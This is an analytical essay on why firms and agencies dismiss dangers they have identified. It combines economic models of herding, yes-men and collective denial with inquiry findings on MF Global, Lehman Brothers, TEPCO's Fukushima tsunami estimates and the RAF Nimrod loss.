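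Over the manager's three years, silence costs the firm nearly 3 and earns the manager 1.38, so both would gain if the firm paid 1.5 for the warning. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, worked out when such a bargain is possible. In their model, an employee chooses how hard to work on a project, then privately learns how likely it is to succeed and reports to the employer. The project's final result determines the employee's pay, which cannot fall below a fixed minimum.

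An employee loses nothing by reporting honestly if the employer does nothing in response that could alter the project's outcome, because the employee's pay still depends on how the project turns out. The employer might, for example, make a separate investment that pays off if the project goes badly. A bank would be in much the same position if it bought protection against the shock and left the manager's business alone.

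If the employer cancels the project, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded, so the employer cannot tell a hard worker with bad luck from a lazy one. Levitt and Snyder find that the employer should pay an employee who gives warning less than one whose project succeeds, but more than one whose project fails without warning. This payment weakens the incentive to work hard. The employer does best by promising to let some projects continue even though they will probably lose money. If employees would not believe that promise, the employer may do better not to ask for warnings.

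The bargain works only if the project finishes while the employee can still gain or lose by the result. If a shock comes once in twenty-five years on average, a manager who stays silent has an 88 per cent chance of completing three good years and leaving before it comes, so the penalty for failing without warning would rarely apply. A firm that offered 1.5 for every ruinous scenario would also probably receive a great many, since they are easy to write and almost none would come true or be refuted during the manager's time there.

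### The wording of the file

Directors often have to respond in writing because the staff have already run the test. If they openly accept the risk and the shock comes, shareholders and creditors can use the document in court to show that the directors knew. Calling the path implausible makes the document a record of a mistake instead, which is much easier to defend. A record showing that nobody examined the path may protect them even more.

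Courts can also penalise silence. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, modelled firms that investors can sue for failing to disclose unfavourable information, and concluded that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to the market. Levitt and Snyder cite a related result by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who showed that the right mix of penalties can induce firms to report their own harmful acts. But such laws work best when somebody can later establish what the firm knew, which is easier for a hidden loss that leaves traces in the accounts than for a judgement about probability. A director who called a 4 per cent danger implausible can say that it looked like 0.4 per cent at the time, and that would be very hard to disprove.

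The risk function, the staff who measure and limit the firm's risks, may struggle to get a dismissed failure path taken seriously. Haldane compares decisions inside a bank to an arm-wrestle between risk managers and risk-takers, which becomes one-sided when returns are high and dangers seem remote. In the example, a risk manager who persuaded the board to halve the business would cost the firm 1 a year, and everyone could see that cost. If ten years passed without a shock, which is the likelier outcome, the risk manager would have cost the firm 10 and saved it nothing. A risk manager who had halved a perfectly safe business would have the same record. Competition between banks adds to the pressure. Haldane reports that the Bank of England's market contacts described "keeping up with the Jones's" as a potent force while returns were rising.

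A bank that wanted a mild stress test could get one without falsifying anything, by using a short historical record. The FSA required banks to simulate a 1-in-25-year stress. According to Haldane, the worst figure for British economic growth in the twenty-five years before 2007 was a fall of 1.4 per cent, while the average 1-in-25-year stress over the full record, which goes back to 1857, was a fall of 3.8 per cent. A bank could choose the shorter record because it was more comfortable, or because everybody used it and the data were better, and the resulting test would look the same in either case.

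Some banks seem to have had little use for the results. When officials later asked them to run a common scenario much like the crisis then under way, some replied that they ran stress tests only once a year, for the regulator, and that a new one would take months. Haldane concluded that banks had been using the tests to manage their regulators, which he called "regulatory camouflage".

### Being wrong in company

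Managers also care what potential employers think of their judgement. Scharfstein and Stein showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) that this can make it rational for a manager to copy other managers and ignore private information, even though the result is bad for everyone else.

Suppose that managers at two banks must each say whether a failure path is real. Each manager is equally likely to be able or not, and neither knows which. Able managers all see the same evidence, which is right four times out of five. The others see evidence that is right only half the time. In *Reputational Herding*, a set of lecture slides, Moreno de Barreda (2011) describes able people as seeing "a piece of the same truth". Future employers can't observe ability, so they use Bayes's rule to revise their opinions of the managers based only on what each said and what happened.

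| Outcome | Chance that the second manager is able, in employers' eyes |
|---|---|
| Both managers right | 65% |
| Second right, first wrong | 53% |
| Both wrong | 46% |
| Second wrong, first right | 13% |

Economists say that managers who are wrong together "share the blame." Each loses little, because employers suspect that the able managers all saw the same misleading evidence.

Suppose the first manager calls the path implausible, but the second manager's staff have found evidence that it is real. If the path was as likely to be real as not beforehand, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second manager still puts the odds at fifty-fifty. Contradicting the first manager gives the second an expected reputation of 33 per cent, the average of 53 and 13, while agreeing gives about 56. Employers may eventually realise that the second manager would have agreed whatever the evidence.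 They then learn nothing from the agreement, and the second manager's reputation stays at 50, which is still better than 33.

John Maynard Keynes made the general point in 1936, in a line quoted in *On the Failures of Bonus Plans* (2015): "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". The table doesn't quite support this, since the manager who is right alone does slightly better than the one who is wrong in company. The second manager's main fear should be of being wrong alone.

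Scharfstein and Stein thought that this result required able people to make the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it generally doesn't. Shared mistakes are necessary only in a special case of the original model, where the starting odds keep managers from learning anything about their own ability from their evidence. With other odds, managers can herd even if their evidence is independent.

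Ottaviani and Sørensen's version suits rare shocks better and leads to a bleaker result. Suppose the chance of a shock is 4 per cent and a manager has nobody to copy. Because the manager may or may not be able, the evidence is right 65 per cent of the time, and a warning sign raises the estimate only from 4 per cent to about 7. A manager who announces the danger will therefore look wrong 93 times in 100. The expected reputation is 31 per cent after a warning and 59 per cent after a reassurance. Under their condition for this symmetrical case, the manager will report a warning sign honestly only if it raises the probability of the event to at least one half, which few warnings about a rare disaster could do.

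This argument assumes that employers judge a warning as simply right or wrong. A manager who put the chance of a shock at 7 per cent would not be wrong just because none followed, and an employer could fairly check a long series of such forecasts. But the official standard of "severe but plausible" requires a yes-or-no judgement, and a manager might see only one shock in a career.

The evidence on herding comes mostly from stock analysts and investment newsletters, whose forecasts can be checked within months. *A Peer-based Model of Fat-tailed Outcomes* (2013) cites work by Harrison Hong and colleagues, who found that inexperienced analysts were more likely to lose their jobs for bold forecasts that departed from the consensus. It also cites John Graham's finding that more reputable newsletters herd more. By contrast, *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a more recent study,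 compares analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability, and supports a model in which a high reputation makes people less likely to herd. Reputation seems to affect what forecasters are willing to say, but it isn't settled whether a respected senior manager would be more willing to contradict the consensus than a junior one.

Directors can also protect one another's reputations inside the boardroom. The survey *Learning from Experts* (2008) reports a proof by Bauke Visser and Otto Swank that committee members who worry about their reputations will present a united front, and that this worry may distort the decision. Minutes recording unanimous agreement that a scenario is implausible may therefore be poor evidence of how many directors thought so.

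### Reporting what the boss believes

Before a board can judge a failure path, the people who found it have to report it to their superiors. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explained why they might change it first. A firm that cannot measure an employee's work directly has to rely on a supervisor's opinion, and the supervisor will compare the employee's findings with what the supervisor already thinks. The firm needs this comparison to reward effort, because an employee who works hard should usually get near the truth, and so should the supervisor. But the employee can also do well by working out what the supervisor thinks and reporting something close to it.

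Suppose an analyst calculates that a shock would cost the bank 10, but everyone further up believes it would cost 2. The analyst reports the midpoint, 6. The head of the department does the same and passes on 4, and the division passes on 3, so most of the loss has been removed without anyone telling an outrageous lie. The board sees that 3 is close to the 2 it expected and takes it as independent confirmation.

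Prendergast's argument applies especially to rare shocks. If the bank learned the true loss next year, it could check the analyst's estimate against it and pay accordingly. When the true loss may not be known for decades, the bank can only judge the estimate against the supervisor's opinion. Prendergast shows that a firm may therefore prefer not to tie pay to performance, so that its employees stay honest, even though they will work less hard.

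There are two good objections to Prendergast's model. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a well-designed contract can get both hard work and truthful reports out of an employee in his setting, so yes-men are not inevitable. The second objection comes from *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, which points out that a boss in the model should hide any opinion until the employees have reported, since otherwise they can copy it. Real bosses with yes-men usually make their views clear. The post suggests that these bosses have bosses of their own, who will think badly of a manager whose staff disagree with him. If so, a department head wants agreement for its own sake, and would be embarrassed by the analyst's 10 even if it was correct.

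Prendergast's employees knowingly shade the truth, although their boss would rather have an accurate figure. An analyst could solve that problem by speaking to the chief executive in private. But Roland Bénabou, an economist at Princeton, notes that decision-makers have repeatedly ignored confidential and highly credible warnings, with disastrous results for themselves. He wanted a model in which people come to believe the comfortable view.

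### How denial spreads

*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models a group of people who share a project. They all receive the same news about it, which may be good or bad. Each person either accepts bad news or denies it by ignoring it, explaining it away or forgetting it. They then decide separately whether to put more effort into the project. While they wait for the result, they look forward to success or dread failure, and people deny bad news to spare themselves the dread. The result depends on what they did, not on what they believed.

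Each person's final payoff is

θ × [α × own action + (1 − α) × average action of the others],

where an action is 1 for pressing on and 0 for stopping. θ is the value of the project, positive after good news and possibly negative after bad. α measures how far a person's fate depends on his or her own decision.

Take a bank whose managers must each decide whether to keep making a certain type of loan. Lending costs a manager 0.2 in effort. Only a fifth of each manager's fate depends on his or her own lending (α = 0.2). If the loans are sound and everybody lends, each manager ends up with 2, and if the loans are bad each loses 3. Sound loans had a 90 per cent chance at the outset. Hope and dread count for 0.3 of the result that the manager expects. (The example ignores discounting and any direct cost of denial, both of which Bénabou includes.)

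Bad news now arrives. One manager's total payoff depends on how the others take it.

| | Others accept the news and stop lending | Others deny it and keep lending |
|---|---|---|
| Manager accepts it | 0 | −3.12 |
| Manager denies it | −0.20 | −2.75 |

If the others stop, a manager who also stops has nothing to lose or dread. A manager in denial loses 0.2 through effort, gains 0.6 from pleasant anticipation, and then loses 0.6 on the loans, for a total of −0.20, so accepting the news is better.

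If the others keep lending, the manager will lose 2.4 through their loans whatever he or she does. Accepting the news also means living with the prospect of that loss, which lowers the payoff by a further 0.72, to −3.12. A manager who denies the news eventually loses more, 3 plus 0.2 for the effort of denial, but is fairly cheerful while waiting. That cheerfulness is worth 0.45 rather than 0.6, because people who habitually deny bad news know their optimism may be unfounded and put the chance of sound loans back at 90 per cent. The total for denial is −2.75, so denial is now better.

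The same bank with the same news can therefore settle into either pattern, and no manager would gain by being the only one to depart from it. Everyone would be much better off if they all accepted the news.

In general, a manager's gain from denial is

−c + (1 + s)αθ<sub>L</sub> + s × r × [θ<sub>H</sub> − θ<sub>L</sub> + (1 − α)λθ<sub>L</sub>].

Here c is the cost of effort, s is the weight of hope and dread, and θ<sub>H</sub> and θ<sub>L</sub> are the project's value after good and bad news. The manager's trust in his or her own optimism is r, and λ is the share of the others who accept the bad news. λ appears only once, multiplied by θ<sub>L</sub>. If θ<sub>L</sub> is negative, so that pressing on after bad news does harm, denial becomes more attractive as more of the others deny the news. Bénabou calls this Mutually Assured Delusion. If θ<sub>L</sub> is positive, the effect reverses. For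 example, a sports team that keeps trying after a bad first half helps all its members, so a player whose team-mates are still trying finds it easier to accept that the team is behind.

Both patterns can last only if others' denial does enough damage. The condition is

(1 − q)(θ<sub>H</sub> − θ<sub>L</sub>) < (1 − α)(−θ<sub>L</sub>),

where q is the initial chance of good news. On the left is the comfort that deniers lose because they cannot fully trust themselves, here 0.1 × 5, or 0.5. On the right is the harm from other people's denial that a manager can avoid thinking about, here 0.8 × 3, or 2.4. With these numbers, both patterns are possible when hope and dread have a weight between about 0.21 and 0.40. Below that range everyone faces the facts, and above it nobody does.

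A manager who owned the whole business (α = 1) would accept bad news, even if the same person would join a group in denying it, because denial would bring a total loss of 2.6 and acceptance would bring none. Denial should be most common among people who depend on the same outcome and cannot easily leave, such as employees whose savings, pensions and reputations are tied to one firm.

Worse news doesn't necessarily end a manager's denial, because it makes everyone else's mistakes more frightening as well as making the manager's own mistake more damaging. If the loss in the example rises from 3 to 7, a manager surrounded by deniers still prefers denial (6.87 against 7.28, where lower is better).

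### From the top down

People in a hierarchy don't affect one another equally. An analyst may lose a job if the chief executive misjudges the market, but the chief executive is hardly affected if the analyst works too hard on a doomed project. Bénabou shows that when the imbalance is large enough, the superior's attitude to bad news depends only on the superior's own temperament and stakes, and the subordinate adopts the same attitude. This follows from the table if a single chief executive replaces "the others", because the analyst then accepts or denies the news as the chief executive does. The analyst has some influence in return only when both are partly in denial. The same reasoning applies however many layers the firm has.

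An employee in Prendergast's model would answer an anonymous survey honestly, but one in Bénabou's would still repeat the official view because they believe it.

A disagreement over the space shuttle's safety fits this part of the model badly. *Groupthink* (Bénabou 2008), an earlier version of the paper, quoted Richard Feynman's observation that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. The managers had not passed their beliefs on to the engineers. Perhaps people who handle the evidence every day find it harder to forget, which in Bénabou's terms would be a high cost of denial.

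Before any news arrives, the managers in the example would all vote to protect people who bring bad news, because collective denial leaves each of them worse off by 0.41 on average. Part of this loss comes in good times, because people who know they tend to deny bad news cannot fully enjoy good news. Once the bad news has come and the money is committed, anyone who repeats it only adds to their dread, so the same managers have a reason to silence that person. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra.

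The model makes two strong assumptions, that people can choose, consciously or not, what they remember, and that they enjoy hope enough to give up money for it. Bénabou supports this with experiments in which people were given objective information about their rank on intelligence tests. They revised their opinions of themselves less after bad news than after good, and some paid to avoid learning their exact score. When the ranks were random, the bias disappeared. He also cites a study of mutual fund managers, who traded more actively after a successful year but didn't trade significantly less after a poor one. None of this shows denial spreading from one colleague to another, and in 2013 Bénabou acknowledged that no formal study had yet examined motivated thinking across a whole firm or market.

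The mechanism would also fail where people can easily leave, or where they keep seeing the bad news in a form they cannot ignore, such as a daily market price. Failure scenarios have no daily price to remind people of them, because the disaster hasn't happened.

Bénabou gives a second version of the model without selective memory, in which people decide whether to find out. Here too, ignorance spreads when other people's ignorance adds to the risk each person bears. The Dutch banks that refused to calculate what would happen if their conduits could no longer borrow may have been protecting themselves in this way, or they may just have thought the question silly.

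### A sincere belief that pays

The manager in the pay example knows that the danger is real and hides it for 2.77. The managers in Bénabou's bank, by contrast, keep lending because they sincerely believe the loans are sound. Their belief is also self-interested, because they hold it to avoid an unpleasant alternative and would give it up if it harmed them enough. Cognitive dissonance, which Guttentag and Herring used to explain why bankers ignored warnings in the early 1980s, works in a similar way.

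Money can directly shape a manager's belief that a failure path is implausible. Bénabou cites an experiment by Guy Mayraz, who assigned people to be buyers or sellers at a future price and then paid them for predicting it accurately. Their predictions varied with what they stood to gain, even though the bias cost them money. If a manager's bonus has the same effect, it might make reassuring arguments seem a little stronger, so that the manager honestly reports the failure path as implausible. The 2008 version of *Groupthink* argues that gambling with other people's money and overoptimism usually occur together, and treats them as complements rather than rival explanations.

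This makes two obvious tests less decisive than they look. The first is whether managers sell their shares in the firm, as someone who privately expects a disaster should. Managers who keep their shares probably weren't lying, but they may still have believed what suited them. The second is whether managers dismiss fewer scenarios when the firm changes how it pays them. A liar would respond to the change, and so would a manager in Bénabou's model, because a larger personal share of the loss gives the manager more to lose from denial. Only a manager whose error had nothing to do with self-interest would go on dismissing the same scenarios.

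## What happened at organisations that had identified their own failure path?

Boards seldom have to explain why they dismissed a danger, because most of the dangers they dismiss never happen. After a disaster, though, investigators can read the files and question the people involved, as they did at an American broker, an investment bank, a Japanese electricity company and the Royal Air Force. In each case, somebody had raised, measured or at least listed the danger beforehand.

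### MF Global

The commodities broker MF Global lost $141 million overnight through unauthorised trading in February 2008, and two consulting firms told it to hire a global chief risk officer. Michael Roseman took the job that August. He described what followed to a congressional subcommittee in *Statement of Michael K. Roseman* (2012).

In March 2010 MF Global held less than $500 million of bonds issued by Italy, Spain, Portugal, Ireland and Greece. Jon Corzine, a former governor of New Jersey, then became chief executive and pushed the firm to buy many more. The last figure in the table comes from CNNMoney's *The risks that killed MF Global* (2012), and the others come from Roseman.

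| Date | European government bonds | Roseman's view |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | Under $0.5bn held | Well within the firm's risk appetite |
| June–July 2010 | $1.0bn limit agreed | Cautious about default |
| Mid-September 2010 | $1.5–2.0bn held | More worried about default, starting to worry about cash |
| Late October 2010 | $3.5–4.0bn held | Worried about both |
| November 2010 | $4.75bn limit approved | Presented stress scenarios to the board |
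| October 2011 | $6.3bn held | Had left the firm |

Roseman and Corzine disagreed about default from the start. Roseman accepted the first limit partly because the euro area had just set up a rescue fund for governments in trouble, and the bonds would mature well before the fund was due to close.

The firm planned much of the later growth through a trade called repo-to-maturity. In a repo, a firm raises cash by selling a bond and promising to buy it back. Here the loan ran until the bond matured, so MF Global could repay the lender out of the government's payment and keep the difference in interest. The trade made money if no government defaulted, but lenders could demand more cash as security before the bonds matured, either because the bonds fell in price or because the lenders wanted more protection. On a position of $4.75 billion, each extra 5 per cent of security would take about $240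 million in cash from the firm, even if every government later repaid in full.

By late October Roseman was warning about these demands as well as default. He said the scenarios he discussed with Corzine and others were "challenged as being implausible". In November he took them to the board, showing what would happen if the demands came over one country's bonds, and then if they came over all the bonds and from all the lenders together. Some directors called this implausible too, and those at the meeting disagreed about whether everything could go wrong at the same time.

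If each of five governments has a 10 per cent chance of a bad month, and the chances are independent, all five will have one together in only one month in 100,000. If the same fear drives all five, that will happen in close to one month in ten.

The board approved the higher limit on condition that it would review it early in 2011. In January the firm told Roseman that Michael Stockman was replacing him immediately. When Roseman was asked at the hearing whether he had lost his job because of his views, he said they "certainly played a factor".

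*Statement of Michael G. Stockman* (2012) allows for another explanation. The firm told Stockman that it was becoming an investment bank and wanted a risk officer with suitable experience, and he had been a risk officer at the Swiss bank UBS for more than a decade. He began interviewing in the autumn of 2010, as Roseman's objections were growing stronger, so the timing fits either explanation. Stockman reported to the chief operating officer, whereas Roseman had reported to the chief executive.

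Stockman, who replaced Roseman, thought the risk acceptable for several months. He relied on credit ratings, market prices and assurances from other departments that the firm could find enough cash, which was not formally his responsibility. But in July 2011 he urged management to reduce the risk, and in August he warned the board, so a congressman's suggestion that he was a "yes man" isn't quite fair. Stockman recalls the board deciding to stop adding to the position and let the bonds run off as they matured. The firm filed for bankruptcy on 31 October.

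MF Global failed in much the way Roseman had modelled. Once the size of the position became widely known, trading partners demanded more security, clients left, and the firm ran short of cash. The directors had doubted that so many lenders would act at once, but the lenders were all worried about the same broker, so they didn't have to lose faith in five governments separately.

Roseman had also feared that the bonds would default, but Stockman understood that none had and that all those that had matured had paid in full. Corzine was right about default, and the firm collapsed anyway. Accepting Roseman's scenarios would have meant giving up a strategy Corzine had championed and earnings that Roseman says the firm badly wanted. Roseman was hardly a neutral witness, since he testified after losing his job and after the collapse, but he had put his objections to a full board.

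### Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers left many of its riskiest assets out of its stress tests, so nobody had to argue about whether a scenario that ruined those assets was plausible. The investment bank filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. A lawyer, Anton Valukas, examined the causes for the court and published his findings in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010).

Lehman tested 13 or 14 scenarios every month, including the stock market crash of 1987 and the Russian crisis of 1998. They were meant to capture a 1-in-10-year event, milder than the 1-in-25-year stress that the FSA required of British banks. When Lehman set up the tests in about 2005, it applied them only to freely traded assets, such as shares and bonds. It left out commercial property and stakes in private companies because staff did not think a test of sudden price moves could apply to assets that hardly traded.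 Lehman owned little of either at the time, so the tests were still useful.

Lehman had mostly acquired assets to sell them on, but from 2006 it kept many more of them on its own account. Its risk managers discussed adding these holdings to the firm's stress tests at various points in 2006 and 2007. A draft internal audit of February 2007 advised the firm to address its main risks, including assets it could not sell quickly and large investments in a few areas. Lehman still made a series of big property deals in the first half of 2007 without stress-testing them, individually or together. For a time the tests also left out loans that Lehman had promised but not yet made, apparently through an oversight.

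In 2008 staff finally ran trial tests that included the missing assets. One showed a possible loss of $9.4 billion, including $7.4 billion from property and private companies. Another showed a possible loss of $13.4 billion, including $10.9 billion from assets that the regular tests had left out. The regular tests had therefore excluded about four-fifths of the possible losses. Nobody showed these results to senior management, and staff were still emailing one of them to each other on 2 September, thirteen days before the bankruptcy.

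Lehman's regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had seen only tests that showed losses below $4 billion. It knew the tests left out commercial property but did not ask Lehman to change them. In his testimony to Congress, *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (2010), Valukas called the tests meaningless at best and misleading at worst, because they gave false comfort.

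Lehman treated its risk limits in a similar way. The main one, its risk appetite limit, capped how much the firm was prepared to lose in a year. At the end of 2006 the limit stood at $2.3 billion, and Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, argued for $2.6 or $2.7 billion. Senior management settled on $3.3 billion and changed the method of calculation in its own favour. Within a year the limit was $4 billion. From May to August 2007 Lehman excluded a $2.3 billion commitment to buy into Archstone, a property company, from its risk calculations. Including the deal promptly would have shown that the firm was over its limit.

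Lehman's managers had a lot to lose by applying these controls strictly. In late 2006 they stopped enforcing a cap on the size of single deals because it had cost the firm profitable business. Ian Lowitt, a senior officer, wrote the following summer that firms have such limits because "markets do seize up." But Valukas also found that the managers expected to make money. They thought the trouble in subprime mortgages would not spread, and the firm had gained in earlier slumps by expanding while its rivals retreated.

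He concluded that no claims were worth bringing against the officers or directors over these decisions. Delaware law, which governed the company, protects business judgements unless they are reckless or irrational. A complete stress test might have changed nothing. The directors told him they would have liked to hear more about significant and lasting problems with risk controls, but would not necessarily have acted on them.

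It would at least have pointed in the right direction, because Lehman had trouble selling these same assets when it needed cash. After the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York wrote two scenarios to test whether Lehman could survive a run by its creditors. Lehman failed both, according to a passage of the examiner's report quoted in The Baseline Scenario's *A Few Words on Lehman* (2010). On 10 September Lehman announced that it had about $41 billion it could readily turn into cash. Two days later it had less than $2 billion.

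### TEPCO

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ordered the first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi in 1966 and prepared the plant for a tsunami of about 3.1 metres, based on one that had crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. In 2002, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, it raised the figure to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres, according to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International.

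The same year, a government earthquake body estimated a 20 per cent chance of a magnitude 8.2 earthquake within thirty years somewhere along the Japan Trench, including the part off Fukushima. That is about 1 in 135 a year for the whole trench. The nuclear regulator asked TEPCO to simulate a powerful tsunami, and TEPCO refused, according to testimony by one of the regulator's officials reported by The Japan Times (2018). Like the Dutch banks in 2007, the company declined even to do the calculation.

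In March 2008, TEPCO's staff used the government forecast to estimate that a wave of 15.7 metres could reach the plant, according to the Association for the Study of Failure, a Japanese group that studies accidents. Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the company's nuclear division, heard the result in June and approved a plan to ask the civil engineers' society to review its method. Ichiro Takekuro, the executive vice-president in charge of nuclear plants, had heard the result by June 2010. The board never discussed the estimate, according to Japan Report Plus' *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011).

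*TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, in Nuclear Engineering International, gives the company's explanation that the higher estimate came from a trial run that assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". No large tsunami was known to have started in the stretch of trench off Fukushima, so the staff had used a model of one that struck further north in 1896. Nobody called such a wave impossible, but it was reasonable to ask whether the 1896 model applied off Fukushima. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers was the obvious body to answer, but it had also written the method that produced the lower estimate. It later acknowledged that its members had failed to estimate the scale of the 2011 tsunami.

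Some people inside TEPCO seem to have thought the matter more settled. A 2008 internal paper called better tsunami defences "inevitable", according to a 2015 news report, *Fukushima power plant operator 'knew of need to protect against tsunami'*. Accepting the figure would have committed TEPCO to expensive construction, and might have raised the question of whether the reactors could run until it was finished. Meanwhile, the company surveyed the coast for deposits from a large ninth-century tsunami, and TEPCO (2011) reported finding none in the south of the prefecture. TEPCO met the regulator to discuss its estimates on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a surge of about 14 metres disabled the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

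Japanese courts have been answering different versions of the question of blame ever since.

| Date | Court | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Were three former executives criminally negligent? | No |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court | Must the state pay damages for failing to regulate? | No |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Must four former executives compensate TEPCO? | Yes, 13.3 trillion yen |
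| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court | Should the acquittals stand? | Yes |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Should the acquittals of the two surviving executives stand? | Yes |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Should the award of 13.3 trillion yen stand? | No |

The award, worth roughly $90 billion, went to shareholders suing on the company's behalf and was thought to be the largest in Japanese history. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the district court considered the government's forecast scientifically reliable, so the executives had a duty to act on it. The High Court held that the executives could not have been expected to foresee the tsunami from what they knew, and the shareholders appealed. In the case against the state, the Supreme Court of Japan overturned a ruling for the residents, according to its *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022). The majority reasoned that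 a sea wall built to the estimate would probably not have kept the water out, because the real tsunami was much larger than the predicted one and came from a very different direction.

Parliament's investigators were harsher and found a "distortion of risk management at TEPCO" (quoted in International House of Japan, 2026). But even with years of evidence and hindsight, the judges could not agree on whether the 2002 forecast was good enough to act on, and Muto had far less information in the summer of 2008.

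He was also unlucky. An engineer later told the criminal court that TEPCO's own study had put the yearly chance of a wave above 10 metres at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The disaster came a little over two and a half years after the decision to do more research. Even at the higher rate, the chance of such a wave in that time was about 1 in 3,800. At the government's rate for the whole trench, the chance of the earthquake in that time was 2 per cent. A delay of that length would nearly always have been harmless, but TEPCO could not know that this one would be, and nuclear engineers have to worry about probabilities as small as 1 in 10,000.

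### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all fourteen people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no fire suppression system. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

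The RAF already had a safety case for the Nimrod that should have revealed the danger. A safety case sets out the evidence that a machine is safe enough to use, and British regulations had required one for military aircraft since September 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

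In the executive summary that a training firm reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. Drawing up the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". These included hazard H73, the danger of fire from the hot pipe. BAE deliberately hid the scale of the unfinished work from its customer, whose project team then graded H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

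George Baber, who led the project team, told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in that bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have required further action, as Clifford-Marsh reported. The failure path was therefore on file, with a number and a grade, but nobody was required to act on it.

Luck could explain thirty years without such a fire, as it could a banker's thirty quiet years, and the aircraft had also changed in that time. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling in the air. BAE's predecessor fitted the permanent equipment for air refuelling only in about 1989, so only half of the thirty years provided much evidence about that risk. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

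Earlier, in 1998, an airworthiness team had warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and the demands of keeping an old aircraft flying. Officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes the pressures on the project team, whose parent organisation had to cut its costs by a fifth in about five years. A former senior officer recalled that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. Grading the fire hazard honestly would have created work and expense for the project team, and would have required BAE Systems to admit that it had not finished the job.

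The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had the most to lose from a fire, but Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, that they took no part in the safety case and mostly did not know it existed. He said that people preparing military safety cases tended to argue that a machine was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, so the cases became self-fulfilling.

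### Rejecting, narrowing, deferring, assuming

MF Global's directors rejected a scenario after hearing it in full. They had the best procedure of the four organisations. The chief risk officer spoke to the board, the directors argued with him, and they attached a condition to their approval. Their decision is also the hardest to fault without hindsight, because an outsider would have had to judge how likely the lenders were to act together.

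Anyone with a list of what Lehman owned and a list of what it tested could have seen the problem by comparing the two, without any opinion about property prices. A test that excludes some of a firm's holdings may do more harm than no test, since directors who have seen no figure at least know that they lack one. Lehman's board received results from the incomplete tests.

TEPCO's deferral is hard to distinguish from ordinary care, because a firm that gets a startling result from a doubtful model ought to check the model. An outsider might have asked when the check was due to finish, what the company would do if the result held up, and whether it could take any cheap precautions in the meantime. Without a deadline, deciding to study a danger further has the same effect as deciding to ignore it, but no executive has to say that the danger is implausible.

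At the RAF, people assumed the aircraft was safe before they analysed its hazards, and this assumption determined how carefully they did the analysis. It could therefore affect their assessment of every hazard on the list, whereas the directors of MF Global had misjudged a single risk. The problem was also easy to see, because a safety case with 40 per cent of its hazards still open was plainly unfinished.

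The categories overlap. The Nimrod team rejected a scenario when it graded the explosion "improbable", and TEPCO narrowed its analysis when it refused the simulation in 2002. The warnings also reached different levels of each organisation. TEPCO's estimate reached two senior executives, Lehman's trial results never reached senior management, and the fire hazard on the Nimrod went no further than the people compiling the list. Better reporting might have helped in these three cases, but Roseman's warnings reached the whole board of MF Global, and the firm still failed.

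### The scenarios that never happened

All four cases come from inquiries held after disasters. When a bank dismisses a scenario that never happens, nobody investigates the decision. The four cases may therefore make dismissal look far more dangerous than it is.

Suppose boards dismiss 1,000 failure paths. They are right to dismiss 950, each of which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year, and wrong to dismiss the other 50, each of which has a 1 in 25 chance. Over ten years, about 9 of the sound dismissals and 17 of the mistaken ones will end in disaster. Somebody who read all 26 inquiries would find that the board had been wrong in about two-thirds of them, and might conclude that boards are usually wrong when they call a danger implausible, even though they were right 95 per cent of the time. The reader would also struggle to identify the nine boards that had judged correctly,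 because their files would contain the same ignored warnings and reassuring minutes as the others.

The search for warnings adds to the problem. Valukas's team reviewed about 35 million pages of documents. In that many pages from any large firm, an investigator who knows the outcome will probably find someone who predicted it, along with others who predicted things that never happened. Surviving firms presumably have similar memos. Finding a warning in the files is therefore weak evidence of how convincing it looked when it arrived.

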